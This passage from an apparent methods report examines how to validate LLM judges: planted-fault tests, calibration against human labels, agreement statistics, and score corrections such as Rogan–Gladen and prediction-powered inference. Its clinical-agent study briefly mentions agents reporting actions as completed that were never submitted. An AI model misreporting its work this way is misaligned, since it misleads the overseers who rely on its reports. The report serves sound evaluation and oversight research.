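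The judges did much better when they saw more of each run. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, Δ was about 0 for faults that left the answer unchanged, and the judges flagged 56% of correct runs. No judge could have told those faulty runs from the correct ones, because the two versions looked identical. When the judges also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the records system's responses, Δ averaged 0.75 over all faults. A known-answer test can therefore show that a judge lacks the evidence it needs, a problem that a better model wouldn't fix.

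With this fuller view, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B did best, each with a Δ of 0.81. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 tuned for medicine, had a Δ of 0.73 and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses.

Δ also varied with the kind of fault. Averaged over the judges, it was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and clinical codes, but between 0.45 and 0.74 for skipped checks, ignored laboratory results, misreported values and actions the agent falsely claimed to have completed. Detection rates alone can hide part of this difference. Judges flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory check, but Δ for this fault was at most 0.74, so they apparently also flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs.

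Misreported values had the lowest Δ, 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge had identified that the value contradicted the record but didn't classify this as a safety problem. Clearer instructions might help in such cases.

Some disagreement of this kind may be reasonable. A program planted the faults, and fixed rules set their severity, but no clinician reviewed the ratings. Under those rules, the mildest faults were departures from procedure with no plausible effect on a patient.

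A high Δ also doesn't guarantee that most warnings are genuine. If a share π of runs are faulty, the share of warnings that are genuine is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Gemma 3 27B flagged 85% of faulty runs and 3% of correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty, it would catch 85 and raise about 297 false alarms, so 22% of its warnings would be genuine. For the strongest judge, Ghafouri puts this share at 25% when 1% of runs are faulty and 63% when 5% are. The 25% figure is consistent with these flagging rates before they were rounded.

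The estimate depends heavily on a few false alarms. Gemma's rate corresponds to about five among the 193 correct runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5.9%. At 1% prevalence, between about 13% and 50% of warnings would then be genuine. Everyday runs may also be messier than these carefully checked ones and cause more false alarms.

When faults are rare, the judge with the highest Δ may not give the most trustworthy warnings. The smaller gpt-oss 20B had a Δ of only 0.69 because it caught 71% of faults, but it flagged only 1% of correct runs. If 1% of runs had faults, about 42% of its warnings would be genuine.

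### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

These tests assume that a judge's performance on planted faults predicts its performance on real ones. A planted fault might be easier to find, or so odd that the judge detects the tampering instead of the mistake. Testers plant faults anyway because natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) divide tests for factual errors by whether the errors are natural, deliberately elicited or artificial, and argue that a detector's score on one test may not carry over to another.

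*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted and natural faults in the same hardware designs. Twelve language models reviewed 42 designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each design had a correct version, one with a bug that a language model had made while writing the code, and one in which a program had changed a single operation.

The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) but 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), and the difference was in this direction for ten of the twelve models. A tester who relied on planted bugs would have underestimated the rate of missed bugs by a factor of three. Mahmud suggests that a single swapped operator stands out, while a natural bug is surrounded by code that a model generated to look right.

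The effect on discrimination was much smaller. Reviewers rejected 22% of the correct designs in one condition and 21% in the other, which gives a J of about 0.72 with natural bugs and 0.77 with planted ones. Most of their errors were false alarms, which don't depend on where the bugs come from. The 504 verdicts in each condition cover only 42 designs, so the size of the gap is fairly uncertain.

Planted faults can also be harder to detect than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to spot than the study's natural bugs, and they were more severe on average. But the natural bugs included only those a person had already caught, which leaves out the subtlest. A collection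 of natural errors can therefore be unrepresentative too.

In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), an ordinary program caught all 553 faults planted in evidence for research claims. Two LLM judges given the same evidence caught 61.8% and 57.7%. One of their mistakes was accepting 84.75 where the claim required 84.77. Such faults are hard enough to test a judge, but a high miss rate on tiny numerical differences may not predict how well it catches larger errors.

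A tester can check whether tampering leaves traces by training a discriminator to separate altered items from unaltered ones. When McAleese and colleagues did this, small models struggled but larger models did steadily better, so a strong judge might detect traces that a small discriminator misses.

Even faults that look natural individually can be unrepresentative as a group. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of 196 faulty programs written by a language model for students' work. They also rated the artificial programs more plausible than real student programs. But 46% of the artificial faults were errors in a condition and 22% were errors at a boundary, such as stopping a loop one step too early. Among the real programs, 28% didn't fit any single category, sometimes because they contained several mistakes.

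The mix of faults also affects the average Δ in the clinical study, where nearly half of the planted faults were of the four kinds that judges found easier. In the agents' unaltered runs, the most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and actions reported as completed but never submitted. At least two of these belong to the harder group, so an average weighted by how often each fault occurs naturally might well be lower than 0.75. This is a guess, because Ghafouri didn't test the judges on natural faults.

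There is also some evidence that training on planted errors can prepare a detector for natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a model on false statements planted in scientific peer reviews, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 genuine errors. The model caught all 20, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as about 83%. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250, so only about 7% of its warnings were correct.

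### Mistakes in the test items

Sometimes the intended verdict is wrong. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of designs and found that six of the "buggy" versions were correct and had failed only because of simulator quirks. Those six accounted for half of all the missed bugs, so the reviewers had appeared to miss twice as many bugs as they did.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a mistake that produced a false finding. Ballı had language models write wrong answers in Turkish to pair with correct ones, but a setting meant for the judges' short verdicts cut some of the wrong answers off after a few words. One judge then appeared to choose the correct answer only 64% of the time in Turkish, compared with 96% in English. The gap persisted when he increased the sample from 50 items to 500, and a controlled experiment seemed to explain it. He discovered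 the problem by reading the answers, and the gap disappeared once he fixed the setting.

Edits made by a program are easier to check. In a second test, Ballı ran 50 sentences through a program meant to change a number in each, but deliberately made it skip 20. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20 skipped edits. But this comparison only shows that the text changed, not that the correct verdict did, so the padding phrases in the study of scientific claims would have passed it.

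Ballı therefore recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating any results. If 30% of the items are faulty, a random sample of 15 will almost certainly include at least one. If 5% are faulty, as in Mahmud's original set, the chance is 54%, or 64% with a sample of 20. Items that most judges get wrong are worth checking separately, because they often include a faulty one.

Asking the judge what the fault is also helps. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy hardware designs but identified the actual bug in only 41% of them. Its other detections came from vague or false complaints, which it might just as easily have made about a correct design.

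## Checking a judge against human labels

To measure how often a judge is right about the outputs it will grade, a tester needs a calibration set drawn from those outputs and labelled by people. Planted faults only show whether the judge can detect particular mistakes.

### Drawing the labelled sample

The simplest design is to have people label a random sample of the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has the same mix of easy and hard items as the evaluation, but it contains very few bad outputs if they are rare.

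This matters because TNR comes from the bad outputs alone. If a judge catches 18 of 20 bad outputs, its estimated TNR is 0.90, but its true TNR could be a good deal lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For an observed rate p on n items, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, that is about 0.70 to 0.97. (The simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give an upper limit of 1.03.) Labelling another thousand good outputs would narrow the interval for TPR and leave this one exactly as it was. If 5% of outputs are bad, a random sample has to be large before the interval becomes useful:

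| Bad outputs labelled | Caught | 95% interval for TNR | Total outputs to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 400 |
| 50 | 45 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 4,000 |

The rarer class also limits how precisely a tester can measure J, whose standard error is √(TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + TNR(1 − TNR)/n₀) for n₁ good and n₀ bad outputs. If both rates are 0.90, 400 labels give a standard error of 0.069 when split 380 to 20 and 0.030 when split evenly.

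Nobody knows which outputs are bad before labelling them. Labelling a larger share of the outputs that the judge failed will find more bad ones, but it biases the estimates of both TPR and TNR unless the tester corrects for it. The selective judge from the earlier example of 1,000 outputs has a TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.80. It fails 215 outputs, of which 80 are bad, and passes 785, of which 20 are bad. A tester who labels 100 outputs from each group will find about 37 bad ones among the failures and two or three among the passes. Calculating the rates directly from these 200 labels gives a TPR of about 0.61 and a TNR of about 0.94.

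The remedy is to weight each label by the number of outputs it represents, here 2.15 for a failed output and 7.85 for a passed one. On average this recovers the true rates, but the TNR estimate then depends heavily on a few labels. It would be about 0.91 if one of the 100 labeled passes were bad, and about 0.67 if five were. So the tester needs to label many passed outputs, even though most will turn out to be good.

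Labelling mistakes also distort results most for the rarer class. Suppose there are 950 good outputs and 50 bad ones, and the labellers wrongly mark 2% of the good ones as bad. The "bad" group then contains 50 bad outputs and 19 good ones. A perfect judge would pass those 19, so its measured TNR would be 50/69, or 0.72. Having a second person check every item labelled as the rarer class removes most of this error and takes little work compared with relabelling the whole set.

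The intervals above also assume that the judge's errors are independent. In Zhu's study of science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer. Treating the roughly 800 missing points as independent would give an interval of about 8% to 13%. But five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Resampling whole questions gave an interval of 5.5% to 15.5%, more than twice as wide. A new question may have a checklist line that the judge gets wrong every time, and collecting more answers to the old questions wouldn't uncover that line.

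### Agreement with people across 21 judges

Many testers report a judge's agreement with human labels as a single figure. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) examined this practice in *Reliability without Validity*, using 21 judges, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. The benchmarks were MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons in which experts preferred one of two answers or called a tie; JudgeBench, with 350 pairs labelled for correctness; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

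On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts 84.8% of the time, but its kappa was 0.489. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

Some gap was inevitable. If P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

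P − kappa = C(1 − P) / (1 − C)

which is above zero for any judge that makes mistakes, as long as some agreement could occur by chance. Only the size of the gap is informative, and on MT-Bench it is much too large for the explanation given. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement there at about one third. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would make the gap 7.6 points and kappa 0.77. To get a kappa of 0.489 from the same pairs, chance agreement would have to be 0.70. With two possible verdicts, the judge and the experts would both have to favour the same position about 82% of the time, yet the paper describes the labels as balanced.

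More likely, the two figures cover different pairs. The study's raw agreement leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie, but its description of kappa mentions no such exclusion. A moderate number of ties could produce a gap this large. Suppose 17.5% of the expert labels are ties, the rest are split evenly, and the judge never calls a tie. Agreement of 84.8% on the untied pairs is then 70.0% over all pairs, chance agreement is 0.41, and kappa is 0.49. About 15 of the 36 points come from dropping the ties and 21 from correcting for chance. The real split depends on how often the experts and the judge called ties, but the 34 to 41 points almost certainly do not come from correcting for chance alone.

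JudgeBench has no human ties, but its figures are also inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.964 and kappa of 0.841 imply chance agreement of 0.77, while Claude Opus 4.6's 0.956 and 0.875 imply 0.65. Two judges that each match the same labels about 96% of the time must have nearly the same verdict rates, so their chance agreement can't differ that much. For at least one judge, raw agreement and kappa must have been computed on different items, perhaps because the software dropped tied or unreadable verdicts from only one of the two measures.

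Norman and colleagues also attribute the larger gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels, which they claim raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it. If two raters both use class k for a share pₖ of the items, their chance agreement is the sum of pₖ² over all classes. With two classes, this is 0.50 for an even split and 0.82 for a 90/10 split. With three equal classes, it is 0.33, the lowest value possible for three classes.

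The paper contrasts MT-Bench with the "imbalanced" labels of RewardBench, but its experiments randomised the order of each RewardBench pair, so the preferred answer was equally likely to come first or second. With two balanced classes, chance agreement is 0.5, and the formula makes the gap equal to the judge's error rate. The results fit this fairly well. Averaged over the 21 judges, the published error rates are 21% on JudgeBench and 9% on RewardBench, and the gaps are about 24 and 10 points. The gap was smaller on RewardBench because the judges made fewer mistakes there.

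Randomising the answer order was necessary because RewardBench's standard loading software always puts the preferred answer first. Every label is then the same, and a calibration set with only one class can't measure how well a judge tells the classes apart. A judge's observed agreement and chance agreement both equal how often it picks the first answer, so kappa is 0 for every judge, however good.

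A tester can avoid these problems by publishing the full table of counts, with ties and unreadable verdicts as separate categories. Anyone can then compute agreement, kappa or J on the same items.

The study's second finding is that the ranking of judges depends on the benchmark, and it doesn't rely on the disputed comparison. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Its raw agreement was one point below Claude Sonnet 4.6's on MT-Bench but 26 points below on JudgeBench, which is far too much to be noise. A model can probably share people's general preferences without being able to tell which of two difficult solutions is correct.

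Many of the smaller changes in rank are less meaningful, because the judges ranked seventh to fifteenth on MT-Bench had kappas between 0.435 and 0.457, each with a standard error of roughly 0.016. The researchers also switched off or limited written reasoning in several of the newer models, so those models might do better in normal use, particularly on JudgeBench.

Two judges gave very repeatable verdicts but favoured one position. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. High repeatability is expected here because every judge ran at temperature 0.

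The published position-bias figures may be too high. Position bias is defined as how far the first answer's share of wins is from 0.5 when the judge sees each pair in both orders. If the same answer wins both times, each position gets one win, so only flipped verdicts can move the share, and a flip rate of f can move it by at most f/2. Swapping the answers flipped the verdict on 18.9% of pairs for one judge and 12.2% for the other, which would limit their position bias to about 0.095 and 0.061 if there were no ties. The published figures might be higher because of ties, or because they measure the gap between the two positions' shares, which is twice the defined measure. In the second case, neither judge would exceed the study's own limit of 0.10. The flip rates are easier to interpret, and they are high enough that repeatability was still a poor guide to how far the judges could be trusted.

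### Labels that reward the wrong cue

High agreement with human labels is good evidence only if a judge needs to assess quality to reach it. Chen and colleagues tested this on five public sets of paired answers with a predictor that used only surface features. The predictor matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%.

They trace part of the problem to how people build such sets. Suppose a strong model writes all the "good" answers, a weak one writes all the "bad" answers, and the strong model's answers are longer. Length then predicts the label, and a judge can do well by recognising which model wrote an answer. Controlling for one cue by hand can also go wrong. RewardBench controls for length by keeping preferred answers no longer than rejected ones. This reversed the cue, so choosing the shorter answer is right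 on 59.7% of pairs.

The labels may still be right, since people may reasonably prefer a clearly formatted answer, and good answers may need more words. But a judge that followed the same cues for no good reason would get the same score.

A tester can check whether a judge relies on surface cues by splitting the labelled pairs according to whether the surface predictor gets them right. Suppose the predictor is right on 67% of pairs, and two judges each agree with the human labels on 85% of them. One judge is right on 85% of the pairs in each group. The other is right on 98% of the pairs that the predictor gets right and 58% of the rest. The second judge does little better than guessing when the surface cues favor the wrong answer, which matters if it has to grade a system that writes in an unusual style. The tester should fit the predictor on data that doesn't include these pairs.

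An audit of the judges alone can miss this problem. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most about 0.010) between the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench and the difference in length between the answers. But Chen and colleagues point out that the leak is in the labels. If length predicts the labels in a set, a judge with no preference for length can still be less accurate than a simple length rule.

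### Items with more than one defensible label

Human labels also mislead when the instructions allow more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may consider two labels defensible. For example, a remark might be toxic if its author meant it seriously and harmless if it was a joke. Most labelling tasks force the rater to choose one label, which hides the fact that the rater found another defensible.

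The hidden information can change what a tester should do. In this invented example, two comments get the same forced labels, assuming that raters who find both labels defensible choose each of them half the time:

| | Only "toxic" defensible | Only "not toxic" defensible | Both defensible | Forced to choose, say "toxic" | Find "toxic" defensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
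| Comment 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

A cautious filter might remove any comment that at least half of raters think could reasonably be called toxic. It would remove the second comment and keep the first, even though their forced labels are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, forced labels can show which labels raters find reasonable only if the task has a separate option for every combination of labels a rater might find reasonable, such as a "maybe" that means "both labels are reasonable".

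Judges must also pick one label when more than one is defensible, and they may pick differently from people. A judge that always chooses "toxic" when both labels are defensible will disagree with people who usually choose "not toxic", even if both find the same labels defensible. This lowers the judge's score on forced-choice agreement, and a judge that understands the comments less well may score higher because it usually chooses the same label as people in ambiguous cases.

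To measure the effect, the researchers ran eight language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They picked the best judge by each of several agreement measures, then checked how well it performed in practical uses such as filtering content. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest forced-choice agreement, and Mistral Small came seventh of eight. But Mistral Small best matched people's decisions about which comments a filter should remove, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them 30% less well. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models, reports such losses of up to 31%.

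That is the worst case rather than a typical one. On SNLI, one of the tasks, the same judge ranked first by both kappa and practical error when people's forced labels reflected everything they found defensible. The human data are also partly simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced labels, so the researchers assumed a rate at which raters who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this rate over the range they had measured in the judges, but people may fall outside that range, and using a single rate for a whole task is a strong simplification. The experiment shows that the standard method can pick a much worse judge, but how often it does so remains unclear.

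The best remedy is to write instructions that settle the doubtful cases, or to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie". Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every label they find defensible. If raters have already given forced labels, collecting both the forced label and all defensible labels for about 100 items worked almost as well in the experiments as having both for the whole set. A tie in MT-Bench may likewise mean that either answer is defensible, and dropping ties removes some of the pairs where a judge's habits in doubtful cases matter most.

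### What reliability coefficients add

Some researchers use psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological testing, to get more information from the judge's verdicts. Several of these statistics need no labels, but they often describe the graded material or the judge's consistency, when a tester wants to know how accurate the judge is.

Zhu showed this for KR-20, which was almost the same for a judge's verdicts as for error-free ones, and found a similar problem with the *dependability index*, Φ(λ). This index describes how dependably a test places scores relative to a pass mark. It runs from 0 to 1, so a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that a pass or fail decision is correct. On the science answers, the two were quite different:

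| Pass mark (out of 10) | Judge's pass/fail decisions correct | Φ(λ) from judge's verdicts | Φ(λ) from error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.741 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.608 | 0.673 |

At pass marks of 4 and 5, the judge gets a higher index than a flawless grader. The index treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger set, so it counts differences between the points as error even when every verdict is right. The index is useful for deciding whether a checklist is long enough, but it is a poor measure of the judge.

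Zhu recommends computing any such statistic on the trusted labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. If a perfect grader would get 0.54, a judge's 0.52 is not a concern. The check takes one line of code but requires labels, and a tester who has labels can also report the judge's two error rates.

### Models that separate the judge from the items

*Item response theory* goes further by modelling each rating as the joint result of the item's quality and the rater's habits. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies one such model to judges that give graded scores. The probability that a judge gives an output a rating of k or higher is

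1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the output's quality, βₖ is the quality at which the judge gives a rating of k or higher half the time, and α is how sharply the judge's ratings change with quality. If α is near 0, quality hardly affects the rating.

The researchers run each judge with its original prompt and with three versions slightly altered by typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each version has its own α and β, but an output's θ stays the same across versions. They can therefore attribute a change in scores to the prompt rather than the outputs, which they couldn't do with a simple average.

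They also compute a reliability, ρ, which is the variance of the estimated θ values divided by the sum of that variance and the average estimation error. They interpret a ρ below 0.7 as a fundamental limitation of the model. Zhu objects that ρ also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. If a judge's estimation error is 0.2, ρ is 0.8 for outputs with a variance in quality of 0.8, but 0.5 for outputs with a variance of 0.2. The same judge would pass on the first set and fail on the second.

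A high ρ can mislead too, because θ comes from the judge's own ratings. If a judge consistently rates answers by length, θ will measure length, and both α and ρ will be high.

The method's second stage compares judges with people, but it might not catch this judge either. One measure compares the range of θ that the judge's ratings cover with the range for human ratings. The other is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. Neither checks whether the judge and the people gave high scores to the same outputs. If a judge gave exactly the human scores but to the wrong outputs, the distributions would be identical and both measures could look perfect, even with a J of 0. Testers using this method should therefore also compare the scores item by item.

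Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, did make an item-by-item comparison. They used 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source article. Seventeen fairly small open-weight models rated the same summaries. The researchers then fitted this model separately to the human and machine ratings:

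log(P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

In this formula, θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the rater's severity (unrelated to the reliability above), δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ is the difficulty of moving from rating c to the next one up. Because the model accounts for rater severity, a 3 from a strict rater may indicate the same quality as a 4 from a lenient one. Raw agreement would count those two ratings as a disagreement.

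A panel of models can rate summaries very consistently and still rank them quite differently from people. When 17 models and eight people rated summaries, the human and machine estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 with only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, so it depended heavily on the choice of raters. The models had a reliability of 0.948 for telling summaries apart, compared with 0.859 for the people. Most of that difference probably comes from having more raters, since 17 people as consistent as these eight would be expected to reach about 0.93.

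Cong and colleagues mainly studied which cases were hard to judge. For each summary and criterion, they measured the average distance between the ratings and the model's predictions. This *residual hardness* had a rank correlation of only 0.09 between people and machines, both for the full panels and for only the experts and larger models. The machines had most trouble with consistency, where 74.7% of cases were harder than their median, compared with 50.8% for people. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% for machines and 57.3% for people. An average over three or eight people is a noisy measure of hardness, which lowers the correlation, so the true correlation may be higher.

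Simple features, such as the length and wording of the summary and its source, partly predicted which cases were easy for people but hard for machines, so a tester could use them to choose which cases to send to people. However, residual hardness measures departures from the fitted model's predictions, not mistakes. If all 17 judges overrate the same summary by the same amount, the fitted model will treat it as a better summary, and the case will look easy. A tester who sends people only the hard cases will miss that error, so some of the labels should go to cases where the judges agree.

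## How judge error distorts a reported score, and how to correct it

A tester who has estimated a judge's TPR and TNR from human labels can work out how far the judge's errors have moved the reported score and try to correct it. The correction is usually modest if the judge is accurate, but a weak judge's score of 80% can become a very different number.

### What the errors do to a score

Let θ be the true share of acceptable outputs and p the share that the judge passes. Jain and colleagues' regression for lenient judges relied on the equation that links them:

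p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = J × θ + (1 − TNR)

As θ rises from 0 to 1, p rises in a straight line from 1 − TNR to TPR. The slope is J, so if J is 0, every system gets the same expected score.

An imperfect judge with a positive J overrates bad systems and underrates good ones. Its false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate θ equals (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR), which is about 57% for the selective judge from the earlier examples (TPR 0.85, TNR 0.80). On average, that judge gives a system with a true rate of 90% a score of 78.5%, and one with a true rate of 30% a score of 39.5%.

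If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, A and B, the term 1 − TNR cancels in the difference between their scores:

p_A − p_B = J × (θ_A − θ_B)

With a J of 0.22, a true difference of 10 points appears as 2.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. With pass rates near 80%, a tester with perfect labels would need about 250 outputs per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the 5% level. To detect a 2.2-point difference, they would need about 5,200 outputs per system.

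### Solving for the true rate

Rearranging the equation for p gives

θ = (p + TNR − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it is known as the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*. These are its results for two kinds of judge that both pass 80% of outputs:

| Judge | TPR | TNR | J | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
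| Lenient | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Lenient | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Lenient | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Varying the TNR over a ten-point range changes the lenient judge's corrected score by 37 points and the accurate judge's by 2. Few testers know a TNR to within ten points. If the lenient judge caught 5 of 20 unacceptable outputs in the calibration set, the 95% interval for its TNR is about 0.11 to 0.47, and the corrected score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.61.

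For a judge that passes everything, p and TPR are 1 and TNR is 0, so the formula gives 0/0. It also gives 0/0 for a judge that passes 90% of outputs at random. In practice, small errors in the estimates make the formula return a number instead. If the tester measures the random judge's TPR as 0.91 and its TNR as 0.12, the formula returns 0.67, which looks like an ordinary score. If they measure 0.92 and 0.07, it returns an impossible 3, or 300%.

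When a class is rare, its corrected share can be unreliable even with a strong judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a J of 0.84 and a false positive rate of 3.2%. If the judge called 5% of pairs similar, the formula would put the true share at about 2.2%. But the false positive rate is based on only three mistakes, and its true value could plausibly be between 1% and 9%, so an observed 5% would be compatible with any true share from 0 to about 4.5%. When the judge calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula gives a negative share, which the paper reports as zero.

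The same correction works for graded scores if the tester replaces TPR and TNR with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to outputs that deserve each grade. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tests this on 1,000 simulated papers with six possible grades and a judge that favours the middle ones. The judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average when 250 deserved it, and the correction lowered the estimate to 265. But the standard error rose from 2.4 papers to 11.8, because the tester had to estimate 30 separate error rates from 200 labels.

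### How uncertain the corrected score is

The estimator divides by J, so it enlarges every error in p by a factor of 1/J. The variance, which is an average of squared errors, therefore grows by 1/J². If the tester has judged n outputs and has separate labels for m₁ acceptable and m₀ unacceptable ones, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

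The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the pass rate. The other terms come from the calibration set, and many published intervals omit them.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 judged outputs and labels another 200 chosen at random. The usual margin on a raw score of 0.80 is ±0.02 for any judge. After correction, the margin is ±0.05 for the accurate judge with a TNR of 0.90 and ±0.27 for the lenient one with a TNR of 0.25. Judging a million outputs would reduce the lenient judge's margin only to ±0.24, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

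*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* builds its confidence interval from this variance. It first adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the labelled items in each class, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples. In simulations with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, the intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gets its intervals by resampling. In each of 10,000 rounds, it redraws the papers, draws new values of TPR and TNR that fit the calibration counts, and reapplies the formula. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

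Testers can also narrow the interval by choosing how many labels to spend on each class. The calibration part of the variance has the form a/m₀ + b/m₁, which is smallest when m₀/m₁ = √(a/b). If TPR and TNR are both close to 1, this is roughly

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − TNR) / (1 − TPR))

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends estimating the error rates from a pilot with about ten labels per class, then using this rule to divide the remaining labels. For the accurate judge, the rule assigns 148 of 200 labels to acceptable outputs and 52 to unacceptable ones. The approximation is inaccurate for the lenient judge. It assigns 111 labels to unacceptable outputs, but the variance given by the full formula is lowest at about 179. A tester with a judge like this should use the full formula. They also have to find 179 unacceptable outputs, which may mean labelling many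 more outputs.

### Starting from the labelled sample

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the labelled outputs are a random sample, they also provide a direct estimate of the share of acceptable outputs. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this information. It corrects the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs by the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones.

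Suppose people accept 150 of 200 labelled outputs (75%) and the judge passes 164 of the same outputs (82%). The judge is 7 points too generous, so if it passes 80% of the unlabelled outputs, the PPI estimate is 73%. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

θ = human average on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary PPI, and the estimate is 0.75 + (0.80 − 0.82) = 0.73. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence and the estimate is 0.75.

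If a judge passes everything, its pass rates on the labelled and unlabelled outputs are both 1. Their difference is 0, so the estimate equals the human average for any λ. If a judge instead passes outputs at random, the two rates differ by chance, and ordinary PPI adds that noise to the estimate. With many unlabelled outputs, the best λ is θ(1 − θ)J / (p(1 − p)), which is 0 when J is 0. PPI++ estimates λ from the data, so it gives such a judge a weight near 0.

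Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge with a positive J, and that PPI++ with the best λ does better still. With 200 random labels and 1,000 further outputs, the 95% margins for the two example judges are:

| Method | Lenient judge (θ = 0.23) | Accurate judge (θ = 0.82) |
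|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.270 | ±0.048 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.058 | ±0.053 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±0.057 | ±0.036 |

With Rogan–Gladen, the lenient judge gives a much worse estimate than the human labels alone, and even an accurate judge barely improves on them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that, if TPR and TNR are equal and judging costs nothing, Rogan–Gladen beats using the same number of human labels alone only when J is above about 0.71 and the true rate isn't too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges that the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval.

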